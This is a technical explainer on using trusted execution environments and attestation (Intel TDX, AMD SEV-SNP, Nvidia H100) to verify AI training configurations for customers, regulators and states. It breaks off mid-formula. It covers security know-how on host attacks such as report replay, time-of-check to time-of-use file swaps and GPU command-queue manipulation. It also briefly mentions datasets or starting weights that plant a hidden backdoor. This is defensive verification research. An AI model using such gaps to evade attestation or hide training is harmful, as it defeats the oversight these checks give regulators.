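# Verifying the configuration of AI training jobs inside trusted execution environments

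## What trusted execution environments are and what checking a training job involves

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a region of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. If the hardware works as its maker intends, no other software on the machine can read or alter the code and data inside. The hardware can also sign a statement of which software the region started with, and someone can check the signature remotely. Phones use TEEs for fingerprint login and for guarding cryptographic keys, and cloud companies sell them as "confidential computing"; *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives both as established uses. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, defines confidential computing in *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2022) as protecting data in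 use "by performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Data in use is data that a program is currently working on. Ordinary encryption already protects data stored on a disk or sent over a network.

Apart from its use in cloud secrecy, the signed statement could serve as evidence of how an AI model was trained. A developer would train the model inside a TEE and give the statement to an outsider. At present the outsider has little besides the developer's word. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that an auditor who receives the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the code and the data still cannot confirm that the three belong together. The same code and data can give different weights on two runs, and repeating a large run costs too much. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which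 gives a regulator a report of what happened, from verification, which gives the regulator grounds to believe the report.

### The layers of a training server

A server runs its software in layers, and a lower layer can normally read and change whatever runs above it. The bottom layer is the hardware, which includes a central processor (CPU) and the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic in training. Firmware, the small programs built into the chips and the motherboard, starts the machine. The next layer is the hypervisor, which creates virtual machines and divides the physical machine among them, usually together with a host operating system that the data centre's administrators control. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, called the guest. The training program often runs inside the guest in a container, a package that holds a program and the libraries it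 needs. The program sends most of its arithmetic to the GPUs.

On an ordinary server, an administrator of the host can copy the weights out of memory or swap a data file while the job runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this. Early designs such as Intel's SGX protected one part of a single application. The designs that matter for training protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, which keeps the memory hidden from the hypervisor, the host operating system, the administrators and every other virtual machine on the server.

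In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that produces signed evidence about the training of language models on an Intel CPU and an Nvidia H100 GPU. They trust the CPU, Intel's TDX module (the firmware that manages confidential virtual machines) and the GPU hardware, and assume the attacker controls the hypervisor, the disk and the peripherals. The GPU needs separate handling because its connection to the virtual machine starts out untrusted. The H100 has its own TEE and signs a statement of its firmware and settings, and the two chips agree on session keys before any work passes between them.

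The guest operating system, the container and the training program all run inside the TEE's boundary, so the TEE does not restrain them or whoever wrote them. Moving an unmodified virtual machine into a TEE does not fully secure it either. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), the benefit depends on how far an organisation builds the technology into its network and workloads as well as its servers. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, judges that confidential computing cannot secure an entire system on its own, partly because the software inside the TEE must still withstand attacks from the host.

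### Hashes, signatures and the parties to an attestation

In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell, who directs the Confidential Computing Consortium, explains why isolation must be combined with remote attestation, in which the hardware signs its measurements and a remote party checks them. Someone who puts a job in an enclave because they distrust the host cannot rely on the host to confirm that the job is there.

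A hash is a short, fixed-length number that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives an unrelated one. With a sound formula, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A measurement is a hash of software or data, recorded so that later software cannot rewrite it. Because hashing cannot be reversed, someone who has only the measurement cannot recover the software or data from it. They can only compare it with a reference value, which is the measurement that approved software should produce.

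A digital signature is a number that the holder of a private key computes from a message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. In attestation, the private key stays inside protected hardware, and the chip's maker certifies the public key. The measurements and their signature form the attestation report. The checking party sends a nonce, an unpredictable number, beforehand, and the hardware includes it in what it signs. Without the nonce, a dishonest host could replay a report that an honest machine produced last month.

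Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, reduces the check to three tests: whether the signature traces back to the CPU's manufacturer, whether the measurement matches a trusted reference value, and whether the nonce is the one just sent. If all three pass, the checker has evidence that a genuine TEE started with the approved software.

The root of trust is the hardware, firmware and keys that the checker has to accept on somebody's assurance, because there is no lower layer to measure them. It is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold.

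The standard names for the parties come from *RFC 9334*, written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues and published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The Attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. A Verifier appraises the evidence, and a Relying Party acts on the result, for example by releasing a decryption key. An Endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches to the Verifier that the device measures and signs properly, and a Reference Value Provider supplies the values that the Verifier compares the evidence against.

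In the system of Chantasantitam and colleagues, the server with its H100 is the Attester, and Intel and Nvidia are the Endorsers. The two companies can also supply reference values for their own firmware, but neither has seen the training script, so a reference value for the script has to come from someone who has read it.

Birkholz and colleagues caution that a fresh nonce proves only that the hardware signed the report recently, and that the values inside may be much older.

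Work on AI training uses broader terms. The Prover is a party, such as a company, that makes a claim about its training, and the Verifier is the party that checks that claim. This Verifier usually fills both the Verifier and Relying Party roles in RFC 9334, which lets one party hold several roles.

### What a training configuration contains

To check a training job, the Verifier needs a list of what defines it. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a record in six parts:

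- the data, with versions and the policy for sampling from it
- the code, down to the exact revision of each script
- the software environment, including a hash of the container image and the versions of critical libraries
- the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the random seeds
- the type of accelerator chip and its driver versions
- facts about the run itself, such as start and end times and hashes of the logs and outputs

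The weights that training starts from and the number of chips both matter, but the list has no separate entry for the weights and gives the chips' type without their number. Chantasantitam and colleagues do include the starting model in the evidence they define for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset.

One of their experiments makes a good example. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on alpaca-cleaned, a public set of over 52,000 instructions with responses. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of parameters in place of the whole model, and Unsloth, an open-source library for such jobs. The job ran in an Intel TDX virtual machine with one H100 and took roughly four and a half hours. Suppose that the team ships it as a container, as cloud customers commonly do. Its configuration then has these parts:

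| Part | In the example job | What an undeclared change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | The training script and its software environment | Replace the training procedure altogether |
| Library versions | Exact releases of Unsloth, PyTorch and the GPU driver | Bring in a compromised package, or alter how records load |
| Configuration file | Learning rate, batch size, number of passes over the data, random seed, LoRA settings | Train for longer than the Prover declared |
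| Dataset | alpaca-cleaned, over 52,000 pairs | Add records that teach a hidden behaviour |
| Starting weights and tokenizer (which turns text into numbers) | Llama-3.1-8B, about 15 gigabytes | Start from a model that already has a backdoor |
| Machines | One H100 in one confidential virtual machine | Move part of the work to chips that nobody declared |

A hash can confirm every row except the last, the number of machines, because no file on the server can prove how many were used. This hardly matters with one GPU. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the clusters of leading developers at more than 100,000 H100s, and treats verifying which chips took part as a separate problem.

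### Who checks whom

The same attestation report can serve very different relationships.

| Situation | Prover | Verifier | Who holds the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer checks a cloud provider | The provider | The customer | The provider |
| A regulator or auditor checks a developer | The developer | The regulator or auditor | The developer, or a cloud company it rents from |
| A state checks another state | The state under inspection, or firms in it | The other state | The state under inspection |

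Confidential computing was developed around the needs of cloud customers, who want to know that the host ran their job unaltered and did not look inside. Everything inside the boundary belongs to the customer, which wrote the container and chose the data, so it already has every reference value it needs to check the job.

A regulator can't assume the training script is honest, because the developer wrote it and the TEE protects a dishonest script from the host just as faithfully as an honest one. The measurement restrains the developer only if someone on the regulator's side knows what the measured files contain. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describes AICert, the prototype that came out of Aguirre and Millet's project, and treats the cloud provider as trusted and the AI builder as untrusted. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records hashes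 as a machine starts. According to the overview, the certificate shows that a specific piece of code ran on some data, but someone else must examine the code and the data. The Swiss national cybersecurity centre (NCSC) describes a similar limit for TPMs in general, whose assurance about the state of a system lasts only until unknown software loads. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* warned that AICert was still under development in August 2025 and unfit for production.

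*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a dishonest model creator, but does not use a TEE. Instead, a neutral platform runs the training, accepts only inputs and parameters through a locked interface, and then hashes and signs the record. The root of trust is whoever operates the platform. Model creators have less freedom, since the prototype offers only pre-approved workflows for classification and regression. A leading developer with its own data centres seems unlikely to move its main training runs to such a service.

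Trust is even weaker between states. O'Gara and colleagues argue that credible assurances could ease a security dilemma, in which each side races ahead because it suspects the other of breaking the rules. But the inspected state controls the building and the staff, and it can show some of its training and hide the rest. It also has reason to be suspicious, because the companies that dominate the supply of AI chips are mostly in the United States and allied countries, as O'Gara and colleagues note.

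In the regulator's case and the state's, the job's owner may be the adversary and may also have physical possession of the machine. This strains the assumptions behind the technology. Bertani et al., in *Confidential Computing*, describe the industry's aim as making an attack by a platform's owner or operator not economically or logically viable. A state hiding a training run may judge viability differently from a cloud company that could lose customers. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave physical attacks out of scope.

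### Confidentiality and integrity

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) distinguishes confidentiality, which stops unauthorised viewing, from integrity, which prevents or detects unauthorised changes. A cloud customer wants both. When a regulator checks a developer, the regulator needs integrity and the developer wants confidentiality for its weights and data. A TEE can provide both, which is much of its appeal over an inspector with full access. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol for testing finished models that serves both needs. The developer sends an encrypted model into a TEE, the auditor sends encrypted tests, and the TEE publishes a single result with a signed record that ties it to the hashes of the model and the tests.

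A Verifier depends on the chip to keep the signing key secret, even if the Verifier does not care about protecting the developer's secrets. Anyone who holds that key can forge a report for a training run that never took place, whereas a leak of training data from an enclave would harm the developer without invalidating the regulator's evidence. Birkholz and colleagues therefore call secrecy of the key vital, and they write that in many cases even the device's owner must be unable to extract it.

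Proposals for checking a training configuration differ in what they trust. Some rely on the enclave's own hardware to measure the job and sign the measurement. Others use a Verifier-approved hypervisor and system software to record or restrict what runs on the machine. A third group checks training from outside, for instance by re-execution, which means rerunning part of the declared job to see whether it yields the declared result. All of them face disputes over what a valid measurement shows about what the job did, whether the check covers every chip and every run, and whether the machine's owner or the chip's maker can defeat it.

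## How the hardware proves which software an enclave started with

The argument for using the enclave's own hardware for verification is that it handles the job's actual code and data. A power meter or network tap outside the server picks up only traces, from which someone has to infer what the job was. The processor loads the program, so it can hash the exact bytes and sign the result. OPAQUE (2026), which sells confidential computing for AI, made a similar case when it announced TRACE, a proposed standard format for evidence of what AI systems ran. It argued that documented policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. OPAQUE has an interest in that conclusion, but the point also applies to training, where a developer's written configuration may differ from the one on the machine.

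The evidence available at launch covers only the firmware and the software the confidential virtual machine boots with, not the whole training configuration. The CPU and the GPU each produce a separate part of this evidence.

### The CPU's measurements

When a server powers on, code fixed in the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the first firmware before running it. On an Intel server, an Intel-signed loader later does the same for the TDX module. AMD servers use the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, for the corresponding work.

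The hypervisor then creates the virtual machine, although the design assumes that the hypervisor may be hostile. According to Intel's white paper on TDX, the hypervisor supplies the memory pages for the guest's code and data, while the TDX module controls entry into the guest. A hostile hypervisor can supply the wrong pages, but it cannot hide this, because the TDX module hashes the pages during loading. The module stores the result in MRTD, a 48-byte field that nothing can change once the guest starts.

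In a typical setup those first pages hold only the virtual firmware, a small program that starts the guest's operating system. The kernel, which is the core of the operating system, loads afterwards and so falls outside MRTD. For this later software TDX has four more registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. They begin at zero, and software in the guest cannot overwrite them, only extend them. enclaive's *Attestation Report* gives the rule for extending:

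`RTMR_new = SHA384(RTMR_old || value)`

SHA384 is a hash function with a 48-byte output. The two bars mean the guest joins the old register value and the new value end to end before hashing. If the guest records a and then b, the register holds SHA384(SHA384(0 || a) || b). Recording b first would give a different result. Because nobody can run the hash backwards, later software cannot find a value that returns the register to an earlier state.

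The virtual firmware records its configuration data in RTMR0. It records the kernel, the boot parameters and the initial file system in RTMR1. The guest keeps a log of the recorded values. The log needs no protection, because the Verifier can recompute the register from it and check the result against the signed value.

This works because each program measures the next one before starting it. A malicious kernel can record false values once it is running, but by then its own hash is already in RTMR1. The Verifier therefore reads the evidence in boot order. If MRTD matches approved firmware, the Verifier can trust the firmware's measurement of the kernel, and if the kernel is also approved, the Verifier can trust the values the kernel recorded. If the Verifier finds an unapproved program, it cannot trust any values recorded after that program started.

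AMD's SEV-SNP produces a single 48-byte hash called the launch digest. The Secure Processor updates the digest with the contents and guest address of each page the hypervisor loads, and finalizes it when the guest starts. AMD provides no hardware registers in which the guest can record measurements of software loaded later. A common remedy is to put hashes of the kernel, boot parameters and initial file system in the pages loaded before the guest starts, so that the launch digest covers them. The virtual firmware then refuses to boot if any of them does not match its hash.

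On AMD hardware, measurements after boot need a virtual TPM, a software version of the security component that AICert used. In the stronger design, the virtual TPM runs in a part of the guest's protected memory that the guest's operating system cannot access, and the launch digest covers the virtual TPM's own code. A virtual TPM that runs in the hypervisor gives much weaker assurance, because whoever controls the hypervisor can rewrite its contents. In both designs, a Verifier checking an AMD enclave must trust one more piece of software than a Verifier who relies on Intel's registers.

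| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| What measures the first pages | TDX module | AMD Secure Processor |
| Launch measurement | MRTD | Launch digest |
| Later measurements | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | A virtual TPM, if the guest has one |
| Field for the nonce and other data from the guest | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes |
| What signs the report | The Quoting Enclave, a separate Intel enclave | AMD Secure Processor |

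Software in the guest requests an attestation report from the CPU and supplies up to 64 bytes of its own data. On Intel machines, the Quoting Enclave then signs the report. The Quoting Enclave is an SGX enclave, according to Intel's setup guide, so the server must also have Intel's older SGX technology enabled.

The guest puts the Verifier's nonce in the 64-byte field. Phala, a company whose software runs applications in enclaves, lists public keys and hashes of an application's configuration as other common contents. A guest can include several items by hashing them together. The CPU signs the field without checking its contents, so the signature shows only that software inside this particular guest supplied the bytes. The Verifier can therefore trust them only as much as it trusts the measured software.

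Without such an addition, the report may contain little information about the job. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes running Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers, inside confidential virtual machines. Two groups of containers on the same machine ran different programs but had identical attestations, because the containers started after the machine launched. A training script that arrives in a container has the same problem.

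### The GPU's boot and its report

The GPU sits outside the CPU's enclave and cannot read its memory. Red Hat (2026) gives four conditions for bringing it inside: the GPU must support confidential computing, it must start in that mode, its traffic with the CPU's enclave must be protected, and it must be attested before use. Nvidia introduced the mode with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in Blackwell and Rubin.

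The most detailed account of how the mode works is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), by researchers outside Nvidia. Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked it out by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip on an H100 server at IBM Research and Ohio State University.

Nvidia burns a private signing key into fuses in each GPU's silicon during manufacturing. According to Nvidia, no software, firmware or host system ever has access to this key. At start-up, a security processor on the GPU boots first and checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware for the GPU System Processor, a small controller that initialises the chip. Some of the GPU's firmware, called the VBIOS, is stored in flash memory on the card. The driver in the guest operating system delivers the rest at every start.

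The GPU signs reports with an attestation key, which is separate from its fused device key. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware gives a different key. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and further certificates connect the device key to Nvidia's root certificate. A GPU with altered firmware would therefore have trouble passing as an unaltered one, even though it contains a genuine Nvidia secret.

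The GPU's report holds 64 records, each containing a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also identifies the VBIOS and driver versions. The Verifier uses these versions to fetch two signed lists of permitted values from Nvidia, called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), one for the VBIOS and one for the driver.

The name of the driver manifest is misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reports that the GPU's attestation still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver. The reply explains that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver delivers to the GPU, and that Nvidia's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. A verifier has to check the driver through the CPU's measurements of the guest. This check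 is important because the driver also holds the keys that protect everything passing between the CPU and the GPU.

### The encrypted link between CPU and GPU

The host controls the connection between the CPU and the GPU, so the two ends have to encrypt what they send. While the GPU starts up, the driver in the guest opens a session with the GPU System Processor and agrees on a shared secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys that the two sides derive from this secret: six for the GPU System Processor, six for a security engine called SEC2 and 32 for the engines that copy data.

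Data then passes through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the guest and the GPU can access. The sender encrypts the data before placing it there, and the receiver decrypts it on its own side. If the data must stay intact but need not be secret, the sender can attach a cryptographic check instead. Counters that advance with every message stop the host from replaying old messages.

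Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, observed this encryption on a B200, a Blackwell GPU. They moved 8.25 gigabytes from the GPU to the CPU while monitoring the decryption function in the guest, and counted 17,505 calls that handled a total of 8.44 gigabytes, so practically all the data had gone through decryption. The encryption reduces speed somewhat, most noticeably when many GPUs exchange data during training.

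The GPU holds decrypted data in a protected region of its memory, and a firewall blocks the host from reading it. The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers, which an administrator could otherwise read and change. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the entire 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time. With the confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, the share fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields. They could not find out what most of those fields do because Nvidia does not document them, and they called on Nvidia to explain why the fields have to stay visible.

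They also found gaps in the link. The driver sends commands to the GPU System Processor through a queue in shared memory. The system encrypts the commands but leaves most of the queue's bookkeeping in plain text. The host can see when commands run, and it may be able to reorder, repeat or drop them by changing the pointers that mark the next place to read or write, though it cannot alter their contents. Gu and colleagues reported this to Nvidia as a possible partial breach of integrity. Such a flaw is more worrying than a leak for someone checking a training run, although they did not show that an attacker could use it to change a computation's result.

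### What Nvidia has published

Nvidia has published overviews, such as *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), and the source code of its Linux kernel driver and attestation tools. It keeps the source code closed for the GPU's firmware and for the part of its CUDA software that applications use to send work to the GPU. So Gu and colleagues had to combine the open code with patents, a conference talk, forum posts and their own measurements.

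In the talk, one security processor sets up the confidential mode and produces the attestation, while in the patents another processor, SEC2, does both. Gu and colleagues consider this discrepancy harmless because both processors are within the trusted part of the GPU. However, they could not assess the path that carries an application's own work to the GPU, because the CUDA software on that path is closed, so they marked its confidentiality and integrity as unknown. Outsiders have been least able to examine this path, which matters most here because training programs use it.

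### Tying the GPU's report to the CPU's

A Verifier now has two reports signed by two companies' chips, but it must still check that both chips worked on the same job. Putting the same nonce in both reports shows that both are recent, but a dishonest host could obtain a valid GPU report from another server and send it with its own CPU report.

The software in the guest has to link the GPU's report to the CPU's. It opens the encrypted session with the GPU, requests the GPU's report and can put a hash of that report into the 64-byte field of the CPU's report, so that the CPU's signature also covers the GPU's evidence. The Verifier can trust this link if the CPU's measurements show that the guest contains an approved driver and approved software for checking the GPU. The GPU's evidence therefore depends on the CPU's, and an attacker who takes over the guest can undermine both.

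Published descriptions differ on whether the GPU enforces any of this by itself. Asad and Grunseid write that it releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. Gu and colleagues write that the driver and GPU agree on keys during start-up, attestation follows, and the user then chooses whether to switch the GPU to a "ready" state. Asad and Grunseid tested a newer generation of GPU, which might explain the difference, but they aimed to measure speed and say they did not audit any security property. Gu and colleagues traced the driver's start-up code. On their account, software in the guest controls whether the job goes ahead, so a Verifier has to confirm that the guest contains a step that stops the job when the GPU fails its check.

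Intel and Nvidia also give different accounts of which service checks which evidence. Intel notes that the CPU and GPU form independent enclaves and normally need two attestation services. According to Intel's documentation, its own service, Intel Trust Authority, combines them by checking the TDX report, passing the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service and returning one signed result containing both answers. Nvidia has described its service as checking the CPU and GPU evidence together. Intel's account is more consistent with Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, where the stored reference values are for Nvidia's own hardware and software.

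### The Verifier's checks, in order

Intel's setup guide leaves the choice of checks to the Verifier, so "the attestation passed" means little unless we know which checks the Verifier chose. A careful Verifier would take the following steps for both chips.

1. It follows the certificates from the key that signed the report up to the manufacturer's root certificate. The guest delivers some of the GPU's certificates, so the Verifier substitutes its own copy of Nvidia's root. Otherwise a compromised driver could supply a false root along with false certificates beneath it.

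2. It asks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of those certificates, for example because a key leaked. Intel and AMD publish revocation lists. Nvidia runs an online service, which Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes as giving the current status of a device's certificate. The answer should carry a nonce too, since a host could otherwise replay an answer from before the revocation.

3. It compares the firmware version with the oldest version it will accept. Old firmware with a known flaw still has a valid signature from its maker, so the certificate check does not exclude it. Intel's token, as Intel documents it, includes the status and date of the platform's firmware, together with the identifiers of any security advisories that apply. AMD's signing key depends on the firmware version. For the H100, Nvidia's release notes set a minimum VBIOS version for the confidential mode.

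4. It looks for its own nonce in both reports. If the checks go through an online service, the answer has to arrive before the nonce expires. Intel warns that a slow response from Nvidia's service can cause the request to fail, and a cautious Verifier treats a missing answer as a failure.

5. It confirms that debugging is off. A TDX guest in debug mode exposes its processor state and memory to the host, and the IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft format for these reports, gives the mode a field of its own. AMD's report has a corresponding setting, as does the GPU's. Debugging has honest uses: Asad and Grunseid turned it on to trace individual GPU commands. But a Verifier cannot rely on isolation that the host is able to open, whatever the reason for opening it.

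6. Finally it compares the measurements with the reference values. For the GPU, it first verifies the signatures on both manifests and confirms that their versions match the ones in the report. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the company's list of results from this procedure, also has an entry for whether the two manifests conflict by defining the same record. For the CPU, the Verifier compares the launch measurement and then replays the log for the later ones.

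An organisation can leave much of this to a service. Trustee, an open-source program that checks reports and releases keys, sends GPU evidence to Nvidia's online service by default, according to Nvidia's deployment instructions. For offline use, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers an on-premises version that stores manifests and revocation data locally, but it requires an agreement with Nvidia. That version could suit a government that does not want to tell Nvidia which GPUs it is inspecting, though it would still depend on Nvidia's signing keys, as any GPU check does.

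### Reference values that an outsider can recompute

The comparison in the last step is only as reliable as the reference values. Nvidia supplies these values for its firmware, and outsiders have to accept them. The user in the forum thread asked whether there was any way to reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, and the reply didn't give one. Without the firmware's source code, a Verifier can confirm that a GPU runs the firmware Nvidia released, but has to trust Nvidia's account of what that firmware does.

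The developer does, however, have the source code for the guest image and can show it to an auditor. Even if the auditor reads all of it and finds nothing wrong, they still need to connect that code to the 48-byte hash in the report. If the developer compiles the image and announces the hash, the auditor has no evidence that the image came from that code.

A reproducible build closes this gap by turning the same source code into exactly the same bytes wherever it runs. Ordinary builds often don't, because compilers and packaging tools insert the time or a folder name, or add files in whatever order the disk returned them, and one changed byte gives an unrelated hash. The developer has to remove these differences and pin the version of every tool and library. The auditor can then build the image independently, calculate the expected measurement and compare it with the report. The auditor also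 needs a description of the virtual machine, because on AMD the calculation includes the memory layout that the hypervisor will use, and on Intel it includes the configuration that goes into RTMR0.

Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the Canadian AI company Cohere intends to open the full software stack that serves its models, so that independent auditors can confirm that it does not log, export or leak data. Open code lets auditors judge what the software does, but they would also need to reproduce the build before they could confirm that Cohere's servers run the code they had read.

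A developer of a leading model is unlikely to publish its training code, but it could let an auditor inspect and build the code on its premises. The auditor could leave with only the hash, which is safe to publish.

It can be published in a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but does not let its operator change or remove old ones without detection. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, with a single hash at the top that depends on every entry. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes neighbouring the path from that entry to the top. The number of hashes needed grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20. TRACE draws on SCITT, an existing standard for such logs, alongside the attestation standards.

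A log of software measurements protects against a developer that shows the regulator one approved version and quietly gets another approved for other machines. If Verifiers accept only measurements in the log, every version they accept has a permanent entry that others can question. Somebody still has to read the code behind each new hash, and a training team that changes its code every day would produce many hashes.

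### Releasing a key only after the report passes

An attestation report does not by itself prevent anyone from running an unapproved job. But a decryption key can be withheld until the report passes, which keeps an unapproved job from reading the encrypted files. In the design that Nvidia recommends in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the model is stored encrypted on the customer's servers, and a program called a key broker holds the key. The broker checks the attestation and then sends the key into the enclave's protected memory. Confidential AI checks settings as well as code. In its system, a container with a different program, or the same program with different arguments, receives the encrypted files but not the key.

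In September 2026, OPAQUE released a developer preview of its Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed open standard for this kind of policy. It is meant to let a company give a customer its model without letting the customer copy the weights. The manifest file identifies the weights, lists the measurements of approved serving software and specifies the hardware evidence the key broker must receive. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it.

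Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the exchange. The enclave first asks the broker for a single-use challenge (a nonce). It then returns attestation from the CPU and, if the policy requires it, the GPU. This evidence binds the challenge to the measurement of the running software and the enclave's temporary public key. The broker checks certificates, signatures, revocation and freshness, and encrypts the model's key so that only the holder of the matching temporary private key can decrypt it. A dishonest host that relays someone else's valid report therefore receives an encrypted key it cannot read.

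In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE adds two conditions. The broker must decide beforehand which manifest it trusts, because an attacker can write a new policy and sign it with its own valid keys. Permission must also expire unless the enclave renews it at set intervals. If renewal fails, the enclave must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

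Siddique also ran the public example. The broker released a key for the approved measurement and refused one for a changed measurement because it was not on the manifest's list. The example is entirely simulated. The broker and the enclave are parts of one ordinary Python program, the attestation evidence is artificial, and the key is a placeholder.

The public test suite has similar limits. Its 91 cases cover manifest signatures, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and the ancestry of derived models. The reference software passes them all. But the tests of CPU evidence use artificial root certificates in place of Intel's and AMD's, and the suite omits cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. A change of state in a Python program also cannot show that a real server has erased a key from its memory. Siddique calls the result a self-test and distinguishes it from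 independent certification.

OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in the Azure and Google clouds. The company also says that two independent builds of its software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files, which would let an outsider check the kit in the way described above. Even on real hardware, the broker could not tell if a signature was made with a key that an attacker had extracted from a chip.

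A key broker also does not check what approved software does with the weights. Siddique gives the example of a serving program with a function for exporting them. If the parties approve the program, its measurement matches and the export function still works.

The Weight Custody Manifest covers models in use, but the same exchange could govern fine-tuning. A company that licenses out its model weights, or a hospital that contributes patient records, could keep them encrypted until the developer's enclave proves that it started with an agreed training image. The developer needs those weights or records, but a regulator usually has nothing the developer needs. A developer that trains a new model from scratch with its own code and data already has them unencrypted, so it could run an unapproved job without asking a broker for a key.

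## How training code, settings and data are added to the proof

If the developer in the example job raises the learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.02, which would probably ruin the model, the launch measurement stays the same. The training program reads the learning rate from a configuration file only after the confidential virtual machine has started. The dataset and the starting weights also load after launch. A Verifier therefore could not use the launch measurement alone to tell this job from any other job that the same image can run.

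Software inside the guest can measure each of these files as it loads. This is more practical than building them all into the image so that the launch measurement covers them. If the files were built in, every new learning rate would need a new image and a new reference value, and some datasets are far too big to include. Chantasantitam and colleagues mention the Pile, a public text collection of more than 800 gigabytes.

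### Recording the inputs one by one

The guest can use the same kind of register, and the same rule for extending it, that record the kernel at boot. The only difference is that it hashes each item first:

`new value = H(old value || H(item))`

The inner hash reduces an item of any size to 48 bytes, which is what Intel's registers accept. In the example job, the guest could use RTMR3, which the boot process described above leaves at zero. Before training begins it records four items:

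```
R0 = 0
R1 = H(R0 || H(container image))
R2 = H(R1 || H(configuration file))
R3 = H(R2 || H(dataset manifest))
R4 = H(R3 || H(starting weights))
```

The dataset manifest is a list of the data files with a hash for each. Hashing the list gives one short value that covers every file on it, provided the program checks each file against its listed hash when reading it. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues took this approach in *Laminator* (2024), a system that attests training and testing inside Intel's older SGX enclaves.

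The CPU's report contains only the final value, R4. The guest lists the entries in an event log, as it does for the boot measurements. The Verifier recomputes R4 from the log, then compares each entry with a reference value.

If the developer now changes the learning rate and runs the job again, the values change as follows:

| Entry | Item | Hash of the item | Register after the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
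| 1 | Container image | Same | R1 same |
| 2 | Configuration file | Different | R2 different |
| 3 | Dataset manifest | Same | R3 different |
| 4 | Starting weights | Same | R4 different |

R3 and R4 change even though the data and weights did not, because each register value is used to calculate the next. The Verifier can tell from R4 alone only that something differs. It can use the log to identify the configuration file as the source, since the other three entries still match their reference values. A developer who wanted to hide the change could edit the log to show the approved file's hash, but the Verifier would then calculate the old R4, which would not match the value the CPU signed.

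The Verifier still cannot distinguish a corrected spelling mistake from a hundredfold increase in the learning rate. To do so, it must either read the configuration file or hold a reference value for every configuration it would accept.

These measurements are only as reliable as the program that makes them. The launch measurement must cover that program, and someone on the Verifier's side must have read its code. Otherwise, the program could record the approved file's hash but train with a different file.

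A measuring program that hasn't been tampered with can also produce a wrong measurement if it reads a file twice. The host controls the disk, so it could supply the approved file for hashing and a different one for training. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. Duddu and colleagues prevent it by replacing Python's standard command for opening files with one that copies the file into the enclave's protected memory and hashes it in the same pass. The training program then uses that copy.

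### Data that a job reads in random order

The alpaca-cleaned dataset takes up about 85 megabytes in protected memory, so copying it there once is enough. Larger datasets often stay on disk, and the training program fetches records as it needs them. The host could alter a record on disk at any time, so the guest has to hash each record every time it reads it.

Training programs usually read records in random order, and the chain of hashes in the formula above gives a different final value for each order. The Verifier would therefore need a separate reference value for every order the job might use.

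Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this in PAL\*M with a multiset hash, which gives the same result for a collection of records in any order. Their version turns each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers together:

`MSH(M) = product over all records b of h(b)^(M_b)`

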